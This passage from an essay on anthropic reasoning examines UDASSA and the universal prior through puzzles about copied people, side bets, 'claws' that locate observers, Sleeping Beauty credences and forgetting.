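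A related worry is that Anna might be able to control events by threatening to create people. In another of Bostrom's stories, a serpent tells Eve that she can sleep with Adam without fear of pregnancy. The serpent argues that if she conceived, billions of descendants would follow, and she is very unlikely to be among the first two of billions of people. This reasoning works under SSA if the reference class includes all humans. It fails if weights come from programs that output Eve's own observations, because her experience in the garden already distinguishes her from her descendants. Locating her takes the same number of bits whether or not she has any, so the prospect of descendants doesn't change the ordinary biological probability that she conceives.

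### A game with three deals

The index seems to work well for the philosopher, but it has problems when copies disappear. Suppose a scientist tosses a coin. On heads, he leaves Anna as she is. On tails, he makes a copy of her and later shoots one of the two, chosen by a rule he fixed in advance. She can't tell which of these people she is, and the survivor doesn't learn about the shooting.

The index gives Anna a 1/2 chance of being the uncopied Anna and a 1/4 chance of being each of the two copies. After one copy is shot, only one Anna remains in the tails world, so pointing to her no longer takes an extra bit and the odds return to 1/2 and 1/2. The scientist offers her three deals in chocolate bars, two before the shooting and one after.

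| | Uncopied Anna | Copy who survives | Copy who dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deal | +2 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Second deal | 0 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Third deal, after the shooting | −2 | +2.1 | – |
| Total | 0 | −0.3 | −0.9 |

Each deal has a positive expected value given the odds she assigns when he offers it. The first is worth 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 1.9 = 0.05 bars. If she accepts all three, she breaks even on heads and both copies lose on tails.

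The best reply is that the last set of odds is wrong for anyone who predicts a stream. Some programs for Anna's stream follow the copy who dies, and these no longer fit if she is still having experiences after the shooting. Dropping them leaves weights of 1/2 and 1/4, so she should assign a probability of 2/3 to being the uncopied Anna. At those odds, she would lose about 0.63 bars on average by taking the third deal, so she refuses it. With M, the odds between programs that still fit never change.

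This reply is incompatible with UDASSA, which weights each moment without reference to earlier weights. The game is therefore a good argument against combining UDASSA with index pointers. Coordinates do better at the shooting, since the three shares of 1/3 become two shares of 1/2 when one copy dies. But with coordinates, the probability of tails rises from 1/2 to 2/3 at the copying, although Anna has learned nothing.

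Weighting streams also removes this jump, but it requires a choice between two weightings. If each copy gets half the weight that Anna had before the copying, the result is the halfer's answer. If each copy's stream gets as much weight as the uncopied Anna's, tails must have had a probability of 2/3 all along. By her own reckoning, Anna could then make a fair coin likely to land tails just by arranging for someone to copy her if it does.

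Another reply is that if "the Anna who doesn't get shot" is a short description, a program can use it to pick out the survivor before the shooting as well as after. The survivor then has, from the start, nearly as much weight as the uncopied Anna, and the doomed copy has very little, so Anna refuses the second deal. All these replies change the pointer, so the argument is again about which pointers are short.

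### The world and the claw

The calculations so far assume that the shortest programs split into a world and a pointer. A 2021 critique of UDASSA calls the pointer a claw, like the grabber in an arcade machine, and points out that this picture involves two assumptions.

The first assumption is that a machine running the shortest programs that output Anna's observations must compute a world on its working tape and then extract her observations from it. The second is that these programs must contain one string of bits for the world and a separate string for the claw. Comparisons between copies need the second assumption because they hold the length of the world string fixed and vary the rest.

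The usual argument for the first assumption is that specifying laws and a location takes fewer bits than storing a copy of Anna's experience. That may be true, but these are only the two most obvious methods, and the universal prior covers every possible program. Another argument is that we are in fact observers in a world and that prediction with the universal prior leads to the truth, so the shortest programs must describe observers in a world. The critic finds this close to circular, because someone who wonders whether the prior supports the ordinary picture can't comfortably assume both that the picture is right and that prediction with the prior will lead to it.

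The second assumption is even weaker. A program that used the same bits to specify the world and to locate a person in it might be shorter than one that used separate bits. Suppose a string s of 1,000 bits encodes the laws and starting state. The claw could then be the instruction "treat s as an address and read what is there", which might take 20 bits instead of the hundreds that an ordinary address needs. Anyone at that address would have enormous weight, only because the laws and starting state, written in one machine's code, also happen to give that person's location.

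Many readers had taken the split from Christiano's 2011 account. When the critic asked him about it, Christiano said he did not endorse it in any straightforward sense and had not meant the post that way. Another person in the conversation, influenced by UDASSA, exclaimed that their entire worldview rested on a misreading of the theory. Christiano's answer fits his reply to the charge of solipsism, but it leaves little support for his argument about the thick computer, because that argument counts the addresses of the two layers.

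If one accepts the split anyway, some of Anna's copies are more likely to be her than others, as with the coldest spot in the universe and the five clones. In the critic's example, God creates a million identical people in numbered white rooms, and the claw finds a person by the room number in binary. On the machine in the example, each additional digit divides the weight by three. Since 10 has four binary digits (1010) and 1 has only one, the person in room 1 has 27 times the weight of the person in room 10, and over a billion times the weight of the person in room 1,000,000. The weight changes only when the number of digits does, so rooms 2 and 3 have equal weight, and room 4 has a third of the weight of either.

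The critic calls this "soul magnetism", as though short room numbers attracted souls. All the people are equally real and have the same experience, so it is hard to see why a person leaving a room should expect to find a 1 on the door. Treating the weights as degrees of concern instead of probabilities makes them less mysterious but no more appealing, because Anna would then care 27 times as much about someone's pain in room 1 as about the same pain in room 10.

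A defender can reply that the shortest claw surely doesn't use door numbers, and that the real differences in weight may be mild in any crowd of ordinary size. The critic answers that telling many people apart always takes bits, and each extra bit halves a person's weight. Mild differences would also bring back the presumptuous philosopher problem, which the universal prior limits because later copies add little weight. If the first trillion copies had nearly equal weights and each added its full share, a theory with a trillion copies would get nearly a trillion times the weight of a theory with one. Indexing people with numbers of equal length avoids this by dividing a fixed total weight among them, but such an index can't cover an infinite crowd.

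### What the prior implies

The critic's main complaint is that nobody knows what UDASSA's results are, rather than that they are strange. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and ninety if it lands tails. SIA gives heads 1/10 and SSA gives it 1/2. The universal prior's answer depends on which claw is shortest. Heads gets 1/10 if that claw draws a place at random from a region of fixed size, and 1/2 if it draws a person at random from those who exist. If the people wear hats of different sizes, or one of them will later do something famous, a claw might use that instead. It is hard to tell by intuition which claw is shortest.

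One could treat this as ordinary uncertainty and guess. That works tolerably well for the ten people in the heads world. Anna has no idea which of them the shortest claw favours, so she gives each about 1/10. But her ignorance gives her no basis for any particular odds between the heads world and the tails world, and those odds are what SIA and SSA disagree about.

The critic thinks that a guess about claws doesn't approximate the sum over programs, even if all other ideal methods need rough approximations in practice. When someone estimates how far a negative medical test should reduce their fear of being ill, they do a small version of the full Bayesian calculation, with the same structure. A guess about claws doesn't share the structure of the sum in this way. The critic concludes that the universal prior may well be a good model of ideal prediction but doesn't yet help with questions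 about copies, and that people who like it tend to pick whichever claw gives the answer they already wanted.

A forum page also called *UDASSA* gives a better reply, which is that the likelihood ratio between UDASSA and any other way of sampling observers has a limit that depends only on how complicated the other way is. If SIA or SSA can be written as a claw of 50 bits, the universal prior gives it a weight of at least 2^(−50). Someone who starts with the universal prior therefore does at most about 50 bits worse than someone who follows the right rule, and doesn't need to know which rule is right.

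This is an advantage over a lifetime of forecasts, but it doesn't help with Beauty's coin. If the coin lands heads, the halfer loses 1 bit and the thirder loses log2 3, or about 1.6 bits. A guarantee that allows 50 bits of loss can't distinguish between them. The critic accepts that the rival rules may also have problems with infinite worlds, so Anna has no obviously safe alternative if she rejects UDASSA.

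### Forgetting

To count Anna's copies, one must decide how much of their experience has to match hers. The statistician Radford Neal proposed a rule in 2006 that shows this clearly. As Tomasik describes it, one should use every detail one knows and favour a theory in proportion to the probability it gives that someone with exactly those details exists.

Let ε be the chance that any one of Beauty's wakings has exactly her present experience, down to the sounds outside the window. On heads, the probability that such a waking occurs is ε. On tails there are two chances, so it is 1 − (1 − ε)² = 2ε − ε². Her credence in heads is therefore

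ε / (ε + 2ε − ε²) = 1 / (3 − ε).

If the sounds are distinctive and ε is one in a thousand, she is effectively a thirder. If all wakings are exactly alike, ε is 1 and she is a halfer. If she forgot the sounds, her credence would rise from about a third to a half, even though the sounds had nothing to do with the coin. Tomasik adds that one can't use the rule to choose between theories of a universe so large that every experience occurs somewhere in it.

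In 2024 a similar question came up about the ensemble view. If Anna is in all the programs that produce her experience, does forgetting something increase her total weight, since more programs then match her experience?

Suppose a dog ran across Anna's yard yesterday in some worlds and not in others. The Annas who remember the dog have a total weight of 3, and those who remember an empty yard have a total weight of 5. If both groups lose every trace of those memories, they are in one state with a weight of 8. Each Anna's state then has more weight than before, but the total weight of all the Annas is still 8.

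The discussion also concluded that we should expect to live in a world where small details soon stop mattering, because many detailed histories then lead to the same state of mind. The inference can be sound, but forgetting plays no special role in it. If all of a thousand histories lead to Anna's present state in one kind of world, but only one in a thousand does in another, her state is a thousand times more likely in the first kind, and so is ordinary evidence for it.

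Deciding when a detail is gone is harder. Anna may know that there are 195 countries in the world without thinking about it. If only her present thoughts count, she is also in worlds with 194 countries until someone asks her the number. Her weight would then rise and fall with her attention. Tomasik accepts something like this for details that have no effect. If a yellow duck at the edge of Bob's vision stimulates the first visual cells in his brain but doesn't affect his higher thoughts, Bob can't distinguish himself at that moment from Joe, who sees no duck. A stored memory is less clear, because it can still affect what Anna does next. If the string x records everything in her brain, including what she isn't thinking about, she can be in the worlds with 194 countries only if her brain has physically lost the record of the number.

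In an update added in 2015, Tomasik recommends thinking of yourself as all of your copies at once and judging theories by their prior probabilities, without counting observers. Another story from the 2024 discussion tests this attitude. A hundred copies of Anna sit in separate cells. A guard tells one of them that she has been chosen at random to be shot tomorrow, and offers to erase her memory of the warning. She gladly accepts, reasoning that she will then be in the same state as the other ninety-nine and have a 99% chance of surviving, but the guard shoots her the next day.

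After erasing the warning, she is right to be 99% confident that she will survive, because one in a hundred people in her new state will die. But she already knew that the guard would shoot one particular body, and the erasure didn't change that. One copy dies whether they all adopt the policy of erasing the warning or all refuse. Erasing it puts her in a larger group with better average prospects, and her joining lowers that average. If someone extended Müller's theory to people who forget and still let the chances depend only on a person's present state, erasing the warning might really improve her prospects, even though everyone watching would see the guard shoot the woman he had warned.
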